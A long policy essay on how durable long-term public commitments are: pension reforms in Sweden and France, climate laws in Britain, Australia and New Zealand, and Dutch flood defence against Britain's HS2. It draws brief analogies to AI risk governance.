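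The parties could have chosen a much more generous threshold. A public inquiry in 2004 had suggested 1.10, which the ratio has exceeded every year since 2023. The new rule first applies in 2027, for which the agency forecast a ratio of 1.1472. Eight parties going into an election agreed on this rule, which the government's bill said was expected to pay pensioners nothing in 2027 or 2028.

### France's suspended reform

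In 2023 Emmanuel Macron's government enacted a law to raise the minimum pension age in steps from 62 to 64. It had no majority in the National Assembly, so it used Article 49.3 of the constitution, which lets a bill pass without a vote unless the Assembly brings down the government. A no-confidence motion failed by nine votes. The Constitutional Council upheld the law in April (JURIST, *France votes to suspend pension reform law*).

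The law therefore had full legal force but little support among the parties that might govern next. After the 2024 snap election, France had a succession of minority governments. In October 2025 Sébastien Lecornu, whom ThePrint describes as Macron's sixth prime minister in less than two years, offered to suspend the reform until after the 2027 presidential election. He needed the Socialists' help to pass a budget, and they required the suspension in return. Parliament included it in the social security financing law for 2026, which the Assembly adopted on 16 December 2025.

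The suspension is narrower than it sounds. According to Service Public's *Suspension of pension reform* (2026), people born between 1964 and 1968 can retire three months earlier than under the 2023 law (or up to six, for some born in 1965). Someone born in 1966, for instance, can retire at 63 years and three months instead of 63 and a half. The retirement age remains 64 for everyone born from 1969 onwards. In effect, parliament delayed the increase and left the next president to decide whether to complete it.

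Although the suspension is a small change, RTL's *70.000 néo-retraités supplémentaires* (2026) cites an estimate by the head of the national pension fund that it would lead about 70,000 more people to retire in 2026, at an extra cost of €3.3 billion.

As of early December 2026, the 2023 reform was still suspended. The Senate voted in November to restore it, but *Retraite à 64 ans* (Yehaiten, 2026) calls the vote mainly symbolic because the government opposes restoring the reform and the Assembly is unlikely to approve it. The two chambers failed to agree on the 2027 social security bill on 26 November. An Assembly committee rejected the bill on 2 December (Perreau, 2026, *PLFSS 2027*), and the full Assembly was to take it up from 8 December. The government could use Article 49.3 again, or put its own text into force by ordinance, which no government has done with a budget under the present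 constitution.

The presidential election could reopen the question. *Présidentielle 2027* (Bador-Fritche, 2026) reports that Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate, has promised retirement at 60 or 62.

The design of France's reform, as well as the way it passed, may have contributed to its trouble. Pierre Moscovici, a former head of the national audit court, estimates that the pension deficit will grow from €6 billion now to between €30 billion and €40 billion in 2050, so he accepts that France needs a reform. But he prefers the approach of a 2014 law that slowly lengthened the contribution period for a full pension, which he considers less brutal than raising the legal age. He is not neutral, since he was finance minister while the government prepared that law. Still, a longer contribution period is harder to turn into a protest slogan than a legal age of 64.

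### When private pensions went public again

Three countries are a small sample. A larger one is the group of countries that replaced all or part of their public pensions with individual accounts run by private companies. Chile was the first, in 1981, and supporters hoped that workers would defend accounts they owned.

The International Labour Organization's *Reversing Pension Privatizations* (2018) counted 30 countries that privatised their pensions between 1981 and 2014, and found that 18 of them (60%) had at least partly reversed course by 2018. The count needs some care because the organisation is a critic of privatisation and its "reversals" range from abolishing the private accounts to diverting some of the contributions elsewhere.

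Governments could raise money by abandoning many of these systems, and a promise is in danger when breaking it helps pay the government's bills in a bad year. While workers paid into private accounts, the state still had to pay existing pensioners, so its deficit grew. Taking the contributions back eased the deficit at once, and taking the accumulated savings helped even more. Argentina took over accounts worth about $30 billion during the financial crisis in 2008, and Hungary followed two years later.

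Governments have also weakened private accounts without abolishing them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Chile's congress three times let people withdraw part of their retirement savings, and they took out roughly $50 billion. Chile's 2025 reform kept the accounts but added a social insurance scheme. That same year, Lithuania passed a law letting workers leave its private scheme.

### How often politicians override the formula

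Automatic adjustment is supposed to remove the moment of temptation. About two-thirds of the countries in the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, have some version of it in their compulsory pensions, according to the organisation's *Pensions at a Glance 2021*. Quite a few have stepped in when the formula became inconvenient:

- Germany suspended part of its formula for 2008 and 2009 to give pensioners larger increases, and then ruled out cash cuts altogether.
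- Spain adopted a rule in 2013 that held increases to 0.25% a year while the system was in deficit. After protests it set the rule aside in 2018, and later repealed it.
- Italy in 2019 froze the link between life expectancy and the years of work needed for early retirement.
- The Netherlands in 2019 paused the rise in its pension age, then let it grow by only eight months for each extra year of life expectancy.
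- Slovakia cut the link to life expectancy in 2019 and restored it in 2022.

A formula for raising the pension age can last even when politicians must vote on each increase. Denmark's parliament has to confirm each one, and in 2025 it voted to raise the age to 70 from 2040.

These cases suggest that a formula seldom settles pension policy permanently. Several governments have decided that publicly overriding theirs was popular enough to be worth it. Usually they softened or paused the rule; outright repeal, as in Spain, was less common. The cases can't show how often governments override formulas, because that would require a list of every year in which applying a formula meant painful changes, including the years in which politicians complained but let it run.

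### Did agreement make the difference?

Sweden's reform had broad agreement and lasted, while France's lacked it and was reversed. But parties tend to sign agreements they already find acceptable. Sweden's reform left existing pensioners in the old system and put much of the cost on people decades from retirement. Canada's gave both business and labour something they wanted. Perhaps these reforms would have lasted anyway, and the agreement was only a sign that they were easy to keep.

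France offers some support for that view. In 2010 a conservative government raised the minimum retirement age from 60 to 62 despite mass protests and without the left's support. The Socialists won power two years later, restored retirement at 60 for some people who had started work young, and otherwise kept 62. So a reform can survive a change of government without broad agreement.

Sweden in 2010 is the best evidence that agreement between parties also helps sustain a reform in its own right. Pensions were falling in an election year, and an opposition party that hadn't backed the reform could have promised to scrap the brake. But both main contenders for office had signed up to the system. They competed over pensioners' taxes, which the agreement didn't cover, and changed the pension formula jointly. In France, by contrast, the parties Lecornu needed had opposed the reform from the start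 and lost nothing by suspending it.

That is one episode in one country, and Sweden's political culture may produce both agreements and restraint. The episode tentatively suggests that agreement helps most when it includes whoever is likely to govern next, because breaking the promise would then embarrass them too.

The lesson applies only partly to AI. Jacobs's bargain works because unions and employers can both see a loss coming, can each stop the other from escaping it, and would rather pay than do nothing. He says the logic doesn't apply to problems that leave organised interests untouched. The likely victims of an AI disaster have no organisation to refuse the risk for them, so a company can leave it with the public, much as Thatcher's government left the cost of ageing with future pensioners.

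## Climate law in Britain and Australia

The parties that made Sweden's pension agreement still back it. Britain's climate law also began with the support of all the main parties, but in October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal it, though they had led the government for 14 of the law's first 17 years. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014, but the main climate bodies it set up alongside the price are still running.

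Both countries had also created an independent body to advise on emissions targets, so their experience is a rough test of what an adviser can do once the political parties stop agreeing.

### How the British Act works

Britain's *Climate Change Act 2008* gave the responsible minister a legal duty to cut the country's net greenhouse gas emissions to 80% below 1990 levels by 2050. In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government raised the target to 100%, or "net zero", which means Britain must remove as much greenhouse gas as it emits by that date.

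A target for 2050 alone would let each government leave the work to the next one, so the Act adds a sequence of nearer deadlines:

1. The Climate Change Committee, a small body of independent experts, recommends a carbon budget, which is a cap on total emissions over five years.
2. The minister proposes a budget and Parliament votes on it, by 30 June of the twelfth year before the period starts. A minister who departs from the Committee's figure must publish the reasons.
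3. The minister prepares policies to meet the budget and reports them to Parliament "as soon as is reasonably practicable".
4. The Committee reports to Parliament on progress every June, and the government must reply by 15 October.

The sixth carbon budget allows 965 million tonnes of emissions from 2033 to 2037, according to the Climate Change Committee. That is 193 million tonnes a year, less than half of what Britain emitted in 2025.

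The long lead time is meant to weaken the temptation to protect today's voters at the expense of later ones. *10 years of the UK Climate Change Act* (Fankhauser, Averchenkova and Finnegan, 2018) cites an experienced politician who said that members of Parliament worry less about the immediate effect on their constituents when they have to think that far ahead. The five-year span leaves room for a cold winter or a recession.

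Ministers can loosen the 2050 target only if climate science or international policy has changed significantly, and they must first take the Committee's advice and get Parliament's approval. But Parliament can repeal the whole Act by an ordinary majority.

The Climate Change Committee only advises. David Cameron, then Conservative leader, wanted independent experts to set the targets, but the Labour government kept that power for ministers, according to Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025).

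### What the courts can enforce

The Act contains no fines or other penalties for a government that fails in its duties. Campaigners can, however, ask the High Court to review whether a minister has carried them out, and they have won twice. In July 2022 the court ruled the plan for the sixth budget unlawful because it gave too little detail on how the government would meet the target. Ministers published a new plan in March 2023, and in May 2024 the court ruled that unlawful too. The judge objected that the minister had assumed every policy would achieve all of its planned emissions cuts.

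Judges can reject a plan and set a deadline for a new one, but they can't write it or order a minister to insulate houses. The Labour government published the replacement plan in October 2025, and it projects slower emissions cuts in transport and buildings than the plan the court had rejected. Litigation seems to have made the government more honest about its policies without strengthening them. No government has yet missed a carbon budget, so nobody knows what a court would do if one did.

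Both cases depended on measuring emissions in tonnes. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that emissions regulation holds important lessons for AI. However, this reliance on measurement may be hard to copy without an agreed measure of AI's danger.

The duty to reply is easier to meet, since the government can reject the committee's advice in its reply. The UK Government's 2025 reply, *Government response to the Climate Change Committee*, came out on 29 October, two weeks after the Act's deadline.

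### Does anyone listen to the Committee?

The Committee had roughly 30 staff, and its budget averaged about £3.7 million a year in its first decade. To measure its influence, Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan searched the official record of Parliament from December 2008 to May 2018 for mentions of it. Their paper, *The role of independent bodies in climate governance* (2018), reports 856 mentions across 379 sittings. Between 2010 and 2017, speakers cited the Committee almost five times as often as the UN's climate science panel.

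Labour MPs made about 60% of the mentions of the Committee in the House of Commons, and Conservative MPs made just under 25%. Conservatives cited it about half as often as expected for their number of seats. No prime minister had mentioned it.

The researchers also read the six debates in which Parliament set the first five carbon budgets. Speakers who used the Committee's work to call directly for action always called for more ambition. Of the references to the Committee in which speakers took a position on the government, about two-thirds were critical. The Committee seems mainly to have supplied evidence to the opposition, which has no civil service of its own. *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021), a later paper on the same data, calls the Committee a "knowledge broker" and finds little sign that governments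 used it to justify decisions they had already made.

Counting mentions shows that politicians find the Committee useful in an argument, but not that it changes policy. Labour was in opposition for most of the period and may simply care more about climate. Lord Deben, the Committee's chair, made 5.8% of the mentions as a member of the House of Lords. The paper discloses that Fankhauser is a former member of the Committee.

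A better test is whether governments do what the Committee recommends, and on the carbon budgets they mostly have. Parliament has adopted the Committee's headline figure for every budget, but it ignored some of the accompanying advice, including a recommendation to tighten the second and third budgets.

The record on actual policies is much worse. *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) examined the government's written replies to 592 recommendations made between 2009 and 2020. The government accepted 23% of them, hardly any in full. It rejected 47% of the recommendations on cutting emissions and gave a non-committal answer to another 31%, according to CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing on the same research. Advice on emissions was less likely to succeed if it included a number or a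 date. Advice on adapting to climate change was nearly five times as likely to succeed if the Committee had given it before, so persistence may help.

Some of the rejected advice may have been bad, and accepting advice in writing doesn't guarantee action. Still, the pattern roughly fits time inconsistency, which predicts that politicians will accept a demanding target for a period that starts in 12 years, when most of them will have left office, but resist a policy that somebody has to pay for now.

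### The emissions record

British emissions in 2025 were 407 million tonnes, half their 1990 level, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026). The country met its first three carbon budgets, covering 2008 to 2022, and is comfortably on course for the fourth.

It is hard to say how much of this the Act caused. Emissions were falling well before 2008, as power stations switched from coal to gas and heavy industry shrank, and the financial crisis lowered them further. The strongest evidence for the Act's effect comes from electricity generation, which accounts for almost half of the fall since 2008. Fankhauser and colleagues interviewed 33 politicians, officials, business people and experts, who agreed that the power sector would have burned much more coal and gas without the Act, but disagreed about how much credit belonged to European Union rules.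 Many of them had worked on British climate policy, so they may have overestimated its effect.

The easy part is nearly over. About 93% of emissions now come from outside electricity supply, from things like cars and gas boilers that belong to millions of voters. To judge what happens next, the Committee sorts the cuts that Britain needs by 2030 according to the state of the plans behind them:

| State of the plans | Share of the cuts needed for 2030 |
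|---|---|
| Credible | 44% |
| Some risks | 15% |
| Significant risks | 19% |
| Insufficient | 4% |
| No plan | 17% |

Britain's pledge under the Paris Agreement to cut emissions by 68% by 2030 is stricter than its own carbon budget for those years. Parliament set the fifth budget, for 2028 to 2032, in 2016, when the 2050 target was still an 80% cut. In 2019 it raised that target to net zero but left the budget unchanged. The government can therefore obey the law until 2032 and still fall behind on net zero. This is a mild case of policy drift, caused partly by setting the budget so far in advance. Parliament set the sixth budget with net zero in mind, and about three-fifths of the cuts it requires have plans that are credible or carry only some risks.

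### From consensus to a repeal pledge

The House of Commons passed the Act in October 2008 by 465 votes to five on Carbon Brief's count, and 131 Conservatives voted in favour. Their support was partly tactical. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, had drafted the original bill, and Cameron took it up to improve his party's image. Labour then didn't want to be the only major party against it.

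The Act's first serious test came in 2011, under a coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats. The economy was weak, and the Treasury led opposition within the government to the fourth carbon budget. The two sides compromised by passing the budget and promising to review it. For the review, the Committee advised that there was no legal or economic basis for a change, and in 2014 the government kept the budget unchanged.

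Other commitments weakened less visibly. Ministers took 15 months to publish their plan for the fifth budget. According to what one former political adviser told Fankhauser and colleagues, the government hollowed out the Act by scrapping almost all the policies meant to deliver it.

In 2018 most of the interviewees were sure that Parliament had no majority for repealing the Act, and even the critics among them guessed that only about 25 members would vote against it. Seven years later, the main opposition party was promising to abolish it. The Act's ten-year survival and the judgment of well-placed insiders were poor guides to its later political support.

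The Conservatives' *Climate Change Act special Brief* (2025) argues that the Act forces ministers into policies that raise energy bills, make people poorer and drive industry out of Britain, while emissions elsewhere keep rising. The party says it would replace the Act with a strategy that puts cheap energy first. Its leader, Kemi Badenoch, says Britain can't tackle climate change alone.

Defenders of the Act, including May, reply that it leaves the choice of policies to ministers. That is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. Ministers must by law have a plan that would meet the Act's targets, so a government that dislikes every costly option will feel forced to choose one, as the Act intended.

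The Committee now estimates that reaching net zero will cost a net £116 billion over 25 years, or about £70 per person a year. Carbon Brief compares this with a forecast by Britain's budget watchdog that 3°C of global warming could shrink the economy by 8% by the early 2070s. Britain produces about 1% of the world's emissions, so the comparison favours the Act only if other countries cut theirs too. Many have at least passed similar laws, and the number of countries with one has risen from four in 2008 to 69.

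As of early December 2026, the Act is still in force and Parliament is still using it. On 24 June, Parliament approved the seventh carbon budget, which requires a cut in emissions of about 87% by 2038 to 2042, as the Committee had recommended. Holder (2026), in *'A decisive moment'*, reports that Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens passed it with a comfortable majority, while the Conservatives and the right-wing populist party Reform UK opposed it.

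In September, Andrew Bowie, a Conservative, put down a motion for a bill to repeal the Act, but such bills rarely become law without the government's help. Badenoch has since required anyone who wants to stand for the party to commit to scrapping the 2050 target, according to a hostile account, *Kemi Badenoch is a climate denier* (Bright, 2026).

A parliamentary committee with a Labour majority has conceded that the consensus is gone. The Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Zero sum game* (2026) blames a gas price shock and the rising cost of living. The committee argues that these led people to resent the move to clean energy when they should have resented dependence on gas. Whether or not that is right, the promise became expensive, or seemed to, and one of its original sponsors withdrew. The next general election, due by August 2029, will probably decide whether the Act survives.

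### Australia repeals the price and keeps the bodies

Australia's carbon price never had a consensus behind it. Before the 2010 election, Julia Gillard, the Labor prime minister, promised not to introduce a carbon tax. She lost her majority in the election and then agreed with the Greens and independents to introduce a carbon price. From July 2012, several hundred of the country's largest polluters paid A$23 for each tonne they emitted. Tony Abbott, who led the conservative opposition, made repeal the centre of his 2013 campaign and won.

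Abbott lacked a Senate majority, and the Senate blocked him until newly elected senators took their seats in July 2014. A new party led by Clive Palmer, a mining businessman, then held decisive votes. Palmer agreed to end the carbon price but not to abolish the Climate Change Authority, which advised on targets, or the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a state-owned green investment bank.

| Part of the package | What Abbott's government wanted | What happened |
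|---|---|---|
| Carbon price | Repeal | Repealed on 17 July 2014 |
| Income tax cuts to compensate households | Keep | Kept |
| Climate Change Authority | Abolish | Survived, much reduced |
| Clean Energy Finance Corporation | Abolish | Survived, later expanded |
| Australian Renewable Energy Agency, which gives grants | Abolish | Survived, with a budget cut of A$500 million in 2016 |

Palmer's choice was partly luck, and a different party leader might have let the government abolish everything. But the design of the package allowed him to choose, because each body had its own statute and the government needed a separate vote to abolish each one. If a single law had created all of them, he might have had to keep all of them or none.

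The parts also differed in who would notice their loss. The carbon price raised electricity bills, and the government told households that repeal would save them A$550 a year on average. Voters kept the tax cuts that had compensated them for the price, so repeal left most of them better off. Few companies had reason to defend the price either. During its fixed-price phase they couldn't save the permits they bought, so repeal destroyed little that they owned. A trading scheme due to start in 2015 might have given permit holders a reason to defend the price, but Abbott repealed it before then.

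The investment bank, by contrast, made loans that earned a return, and its borrowers wanted it to continue. Parliament had also granted it A$10 billion in advance, in five yearly instalments, so a hostile government couldn't cut off its funding through the annual budget. It now has more than A$30 billion to invest.

The Authority had no such protection. In February 2014 it advised Australia to cut emissions to 19% below their 2000 level by 2020, but the government kept its target of 5%. The Authority's staff shrank, several members left, and its chair resigned in 2015. For the next few years it remained in law but did little.

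Because the Authority still existed on paper, Labor did not have to build an adviser from nothing when it returned to power in 2022. It passed a new climate law and gave the Authority a formal role in advising on targets. In September 2025 the government adopted the Authority's recommendation to cut emissions by 62% to 70% by 2035. Two months later, both main conservative parties abandoned the goal of net zero by 2050, so the Authority may have to outlast another hostile government.

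### New Zealand finds another adviser

New Zealand based its 2019 climate law on the British one, and both main parties voted for it. The law created a Climate Change Commission and set a separate target for methane from livestock and waste, a cut of 24% to 47% from 2017 levels by 2050. Farming produces about half of the country's emissions, so the methane target had better-organised opponents than any other part of the law.

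In 2024 the Commission recommended raising the bottom of that range to 35%. The centre-right coalition then in power had meanwhile appointed its own panel of scientists and asked it a narrower question, which was how large a cut would keep methane's warming from rising above its 2017 level. The panel answered 14% to 24%. In October 2025 the government announced that it would adopt that range, and in November it announced that the Commission would no longer advise on its plans for cutting emissions.

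The panel did nothing improper. The government got a different answer because it had changed the question, and whether "no further warming" is a fair goal for methane is a political choice that scientists can't settle. But the episode shows a weakness in the British model. An adviser's authority depends partly on being the only official one, and nothing stops a government from appointing another.

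### An adviser without a consensus

While the main British parties agreed, the Committee gave them a specific number that none of them had chosen, which agreement alone doesn't provide. In 2011, ministers who wanted a weaker carbon budget had to argue against an outside body's published analysis as well as with their colleagues. The Committee may have decided that argument, though the Liberal Democrats in the cabinet might have won it anyway.

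Denmark's experience suggests that such a body isn't essential. The country relies on formal agreements between political parties, much as Sweden does for pensions, and its climate council was thought to have had little influence on policy, according to ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses*.

An adviser has much less influence without a consensus. The British Committee relies on embarrassing ministers, and a minister who rejects the goal won't be embarrassed that the country is missing it. The Committee may also become a target, because a body legally required to measure progress towards net zero will look partisan to a party that opposes net zero. The free-market IEA's *The Climate Change Committee is no longer just an advisory body* (2021) compared the Committee to an activist group while the Conservatives still supported the Act.

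The Committee also depends on the people it criticises. The prime minister appoints its chair, ministers approve its members, and government departments provide most of its money. Its spending fell by about 20% between 2010 and 2016, even under governments that supported it. A hostile government could leave seats empty and cut the budget further without Parliament's approval. The Committee would then probably end up like Australia's Authority after 2014.

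Almost all the evidence of the Committee's influence comes from the years of political agreement, so it can't show that the Committee would protect the policy if that agreement broke down. Australia's experience suggests it would not. The Authority couldn't save the carbon price, and it survived only because of Palmer's bargain. It did keep its legal existence and a role that a later, more supportive government could revive.

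## Flood defence in the Netherlands and high-speed rail in Britain

Australia's Climate Change Authority was weak partly because a hostile government controlled its funding. Dutch flood defence law tries to avoid that problem by combining an adviser with a dedicated fund and a numerical safety target. Britain's HS2 railway had an Act of Parliament and the support of the main parties, but in 2023 the prime minister cancelled its northern leg without a vote in Parliament.

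### From the 1953 flood to the Delta Works

On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm surge broke the sea dikes of the south-western Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. Government engineers had warned for years that the dikes were too low, but the country was rebuilding after the war and spent its money elsewhere. Within a month of the flood, the government appointed a commission to plan new defences. In 1958 parliament passed the Delta Act, which ordered the closure of most of the region's sea inlets and led to the dams and barriers known as the Delta Works.

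The planners expected to finish in about 25 years, but the last big barrier, the Maeslantkering near Rotterdam, didn't open until 1997. Part of the delay came from the Eastern Scheldt, a tidal inlet that the original plan would have sealed with a solid dam. Fishermen and environmentalists objected, and in the 1970s the government switched to a barrier with gates that close only in storms. It opened in 1986, years late and at a much higher price. Successive coalition governments accepted the delay and the cost without giving up the flood protection.

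### A standard as a yearly probability

The mathematician David van Dantzig helped the 1953 commission work out how high a dike should be. The expected yearly damage is the yearly chance of a flood multiplied by the loss it would cause. Raising the dike lowers that chance, so the dike is worth raising until the next decimetre would cost more than the damage it would prevent. For the crowded coast of Holland, the commission chose dikes that could hold back a water level the sea reaches about once in 10,000 years.

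Since 2017 the law has set a maximum yearly chance of flooding for each stretch of the main defences. These limits rest on a minimum called basic protection. By 2050, nobody behind the dikes should face a yearly chance of more than 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood. For someone who lives there for 80 years, the chance of dying this way is at most

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^80 ≈ 0.0008, or 0.08%

The dike itself can have a much higher chance of failing. If a flood would kill one resident in 100, a yearly flood risk of 1 in 1,000 meets the minimum. Over 80 years, that area would have a 7.7% chance of flooding. The law sets stricter limits where a flood could kill large numbers of people or do great economic damage.

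With a standard like this, engineers can declare a dike inadequate long before it fails. But they have to estimate the probability with a model, because nobody has thousands of years of storm records. Better estimates can also make the standard more expensive to meet, and the Dutch now expect to strengthen more dikes than they first thought.

### The commissioner and the fund

In 2008 a second commission concluded that the country should prepare for rising seas before another disaster forced it to. Parliament responded with a new Delta Act, in force since 2012. The act created the Delta Commissioner, a government official who proposes a flood and water programme each year, and the Delta Fund, which pays the national government's share of the costs. The cabinet must tell parliament how it has taken the commissioner's advice into account.

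The government may spend the fund's money only on the purposes named in the law. The budget is planned more than a decade ahead, and unspent money stays in the fund at the end of each year. In 2026 ministers told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that they had little room to move money between tasks because much of it was already committed under contracts and legal requirements.

About half the money for the main dike-strengthening programme comes from the water boards, elected regional bodies that date from the Middle Ages and collect their own taxes.

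The ring-fence doesn't fix the size of the fund, because parliament still votes on the fund's budget every year. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemming Begroting Deltafonds 2026* (2026) records that parties from the green left to Geert Wilders's far-right PVV voted for the 2026 budget. That suggests broad support, though many parties vote for routine budgets.

It also doesn't protect every project inside the fund. In October 2026 the cabinet set new priorities for ageing infrastructure. A member of parliament then asked why a programme to restore nature in the country's large lakes and estuaries would lose its funding from 2033, while €567 million went to repairing concrete structures. The infrastructure minister's reply includes the question (Karremans, 2026, *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Kostić over de prioritering*).

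### Short of money and behind on fresh water

About 82% of the people behind the dikes now have basic protection, according to the Delta Programme's *Choosing, sharing and adapting*. The programme's Dutch summary, Deltaprogramma, gives the 2020 share as 80%. The share would have to rise nearly twice as fast as it has since 2020 to reach 100% by 2050. The plan always allowed for several years of preparation before the pace picked up, and the ministry says the dikes are generally on schedule.

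Funding is the bigger worry, because the programme expects to have about €29 billion for 2015 to 2050, while its measures will cost about €38 billion, give or take €4 billion. In *antwoord op de vragen over het jaarverslag van het Deltafonds*, written answers to parliament, the minister acknowledges that dike projects cost more and take longer than they did in 2014. The government has agreed extra funding for 2030 to 2036 and will decide in 2030 whether more is needed to meet the legal target.

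The current commissioner, Co Verdaas, wants a much larger increase. Dutch public bodies spend just over €11 billion a year on flood defence, fresh water and climate-proofing, or about 1% of national output. (The Delta Fund accounted for only €1.94 billion in 2025.) DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reports that Verdaas said in September 2026 the total must at least double. Verdaas also wants preparations for replacing the Maeslantkering to start now, although the big storm barriers should last until the second half of the century.

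The hardest test of the Dutch promise is still to come. Parliament could move the 2050 deadline by an ordinary law, and a government short of money in the 2040s might find that easier than paying for the last dikes.

### Memory, maps and the missing water

The memory of 1953 probably explains only part of this. The Dutch did little in response to warnings before the flood and a great deal after it, which fits the idea that voters and politicians respond to disasters they have seen. Spending on river dikes also jumped after 1995, when high rivers forced about 250,000 people to leave their homes. But the 2012 law passed without a new Dutch disaster, and most people alive in the Netherlands today were born after 1953.

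The danger is also easy to see on a map. About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and residents can look up how deep the water would be at their address in a flood. The same dikes protect rich and poor areas and voters of every party.

Fresh water policy has the same commissioner and fund as flood defence, so it provides a rough check on how much such things matter. The official goal is for the country to be "resilient to water shortages" by 2050, and the programme estimates progress at about 10%, with a wide margin of error. *Zorgen over zoetwater* (2026), a report by the Dutch national auditors, the Algemene Rekenkamer, found that almost three-quarters of the measures it examined from the first phase (2015 to 2021) ran late. It also faults the minister for weak direction.

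Drought has no equivalent of the 1953 flood, and it also lacks a legal standard as exact as the one for dikes. Deltaprogramma (2026), the programme's plan for 2027, still lists setting targets for water availability as a task. The Dutch also had centuries of practice with dikes, so the comparison can't separate the effect of memory from the effect of law. It does suggest that a commissioner and a fund achieve much less by themselves.

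DutchNews reports that in the summer of 2026 the Rhine ran lower than it had for 80 years and ministers declared a water shortage. Even so, the water boards fear that October's new priorities will take money from fresh water, according to Nieuwe Oogst's *Waterschappen bezorgd om politieke keuzes over beschikbaarheid zoet water* (2026). AI safety looks more like drought than flooding in this respect, because it has had no disaster comparable to the 1953 flood and no map shows who would suffer.

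### Britain approves a railway and cancels half of it

In 2010 a Labour government proposed HS2, a high-speed railway from London to Birmingham, with branches from there to Manchester and Leeds. The coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats that succeeded that government adopted the plan. In March 2016 the House of Commons approved the bill for the London to Birmingham section by 399 votes to 42, and it became law the next year. In 2021 a second Act authorised an extension north to Crewe, on the way to Manchester.

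The expected cost kept rising. In 2012 the government expected the whole network to cost about £33 billion, but by 2020 an official review estimated that it might reach £106 billion. Boris Johnson's government dropped most of the Leeds branch in 2021. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, the second prime minister after Johnson, announced at the Conservative conference in Manchester that he was cancelling the line north of Birmingham, and promised to spend £36 billion on other transport instead.

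The remaining line is far shorter than the original network, but the Public Accounts Committee's *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026) puts its construction cost at up to £102.7 billion. Inflation explains part of the rise since 2012. The government had spent £46.8 billion by March 2026, some of it on the cancelled leg. The line should now be complete between 2040 and 2043.

Ministers hope to save money by running slower trains, but the national auditors doubt that this will save as much as they expect, according to Civil Service World's *DfT still faces ‘high level of uncertainty’ over HS2 costs, watchdog warns* (2026). Construction continues, and HS2 (2026), the state-owned company building the line, reports that one contractor is more than 40% ahead of this year's target for earthworks.

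The northern leg, from Birmingham to Manchester, may return. Andy Burnham, who was mayor of Greater Manchester when Sunak cancelled it, is now prime minister, and Vickers (2026) reports in *Inside The Government's Plan To Restore HS2's Birmingham-Manchester Link* that his government plans to restore it. The department still has no strategy for selling the land it bought for the route. The committee treats this as a failing, but it could now make the leg easier to restore.

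Burnham's government has also repeated its commitment to Northern Powerhouse Rail, a set of faster routes across northern England. *Northern Powerhouse Rail risks becoming 'another HS2', MPs warn* (Young, 2026) reports that the project has no detailed design after 12 years and that MPs consider its £45 billion budget "decoupled from reality".

### Why the Act didn't oblige anyone to build

The HS2 Acts work like very large planning permissions. A railway company can't normally take people's land, close roads or divert rivers, so Parliament gives it these powers for a particular route. Under the Acts, the builder "may" construct the works. They set no opening date and give passengers no right to a railway, and the power to take land expires if nobody uses it in time.

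Sunak therefore did not have to repeal anything to cancel the extension to Crewe. The Act for the extension stayed on the statute book, and it contained no duty for a court to enforce. Parliament had spent years on legislation that stopped landowners and local councils from blocking the government, but did nothing to stop the government from changing its mind.

Dutch law, by contrast, requires the state and the water boards to meet set levels of safety but lets them choose what to build. If a minister cancels a dike project, that stretch of dike will still fail its assessment, and the commissioner can say so in the next annual report.

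### The commission without a law

In 2015 the British government set up the National Infrastructure Commission, a panel of outside experts. Once in each parliament, it assessed the country's needs over the next 30 years. Ministers planned to establish the commission by statute but dropped the idea and made it an agency of the Treasury instead.

Two weeks after Sunak's speech, the commission published its second assessment, which called for a new long-term rail plan for the Midlands and the North. Sunak didn't have to follow the advice. In April 2025 the new Labour government merged the commission with the office that monitored large projects to form the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority, which works inside government.

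The merger is defensible because the old commission could publish a 30-year plan but had no role in carrying it out, while the new authority can follow a project from planning to final payment. But an official who works for ministers will find it harder to tell the public that those ministers are wrong. The British government needed no vote to carry out the merger, whereas Australia's prime minister needed the Senate's agreement to abolish his climate adviser and failed to get it.

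### Which differences mattered

| | Dutch flood defence | HS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated money | Delta Fund and water board taxes | Transport department's budget |
| Legal duty | Meet the safety standards by 2050 | None to build |
| Named guardian | Delta Commissioner | No independent one |
| Cost control | Weak, about €9 billion short | Very weak, several times the first estimate |
| Visible beneficiaries | People who already live behind the dikes | Mostly future passengers |

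Cost control probably explains less of the difference than it seems to, since the Dutch also overspent, most obviously on the Eastern Scheldt barrier. When costs rise, they can strengthen fewer kilometres of dike each year, and each finished stretch still reduces someone's flood risk. A railway is of little use until a whole section opens, so a government that runs short of money has to delay everything or cancel an entire branch.

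HS2 had organised supporters in the northern cities, but in 2023 none of them could veto a decision by the prime minister. Dutch residents are in a stronger position because cuts to flood defence would take away safety they already count on, and the water boards that represent them have their own money.

A simpler explanation is that flood protection is worth what it costs and HS2 may not be. A legal duty to finish the railway would have forced the government to keep paying for it whether or not it was worth the money.

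### The case for cancelling

Sunak argued that HS2's costs had more than doubled, that the pandemic had changed business travel and that the money would do more good elsewhere. A government that can't stop a bad project will waste money that hospitals or flood defences could use, and it shouldn't ignore what the country has learned since 2012 just because it made a promise then. On this view, cancelling the northern leg was a case of a democracy correcting a mistake.

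A government deciding whether to finish a project should compare the remaining cost with the expected benefits and ignore what it has already spent. A railway that costs 100 and brings benefits worth 70 is not worth starting. But once the government has spent 46, finishing the railway costs another 54 and still brings benefits worth 70, so stopping would be a second mistake. This is roughly the argument for finishing the line to Birmingham. North of Birmingham, the government had bought land and paid for designs but built very little, so Sunak's decision to cancel was much easier to justify.

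The two halves of the line depended on each other. The committee found in 2024 that the remaining line was very poor value, with total costs significantly outweighing its benefits, partly because it would no longer carry high-speed trains on to the North. That loss should be weighed against the money saved by the cancellation.

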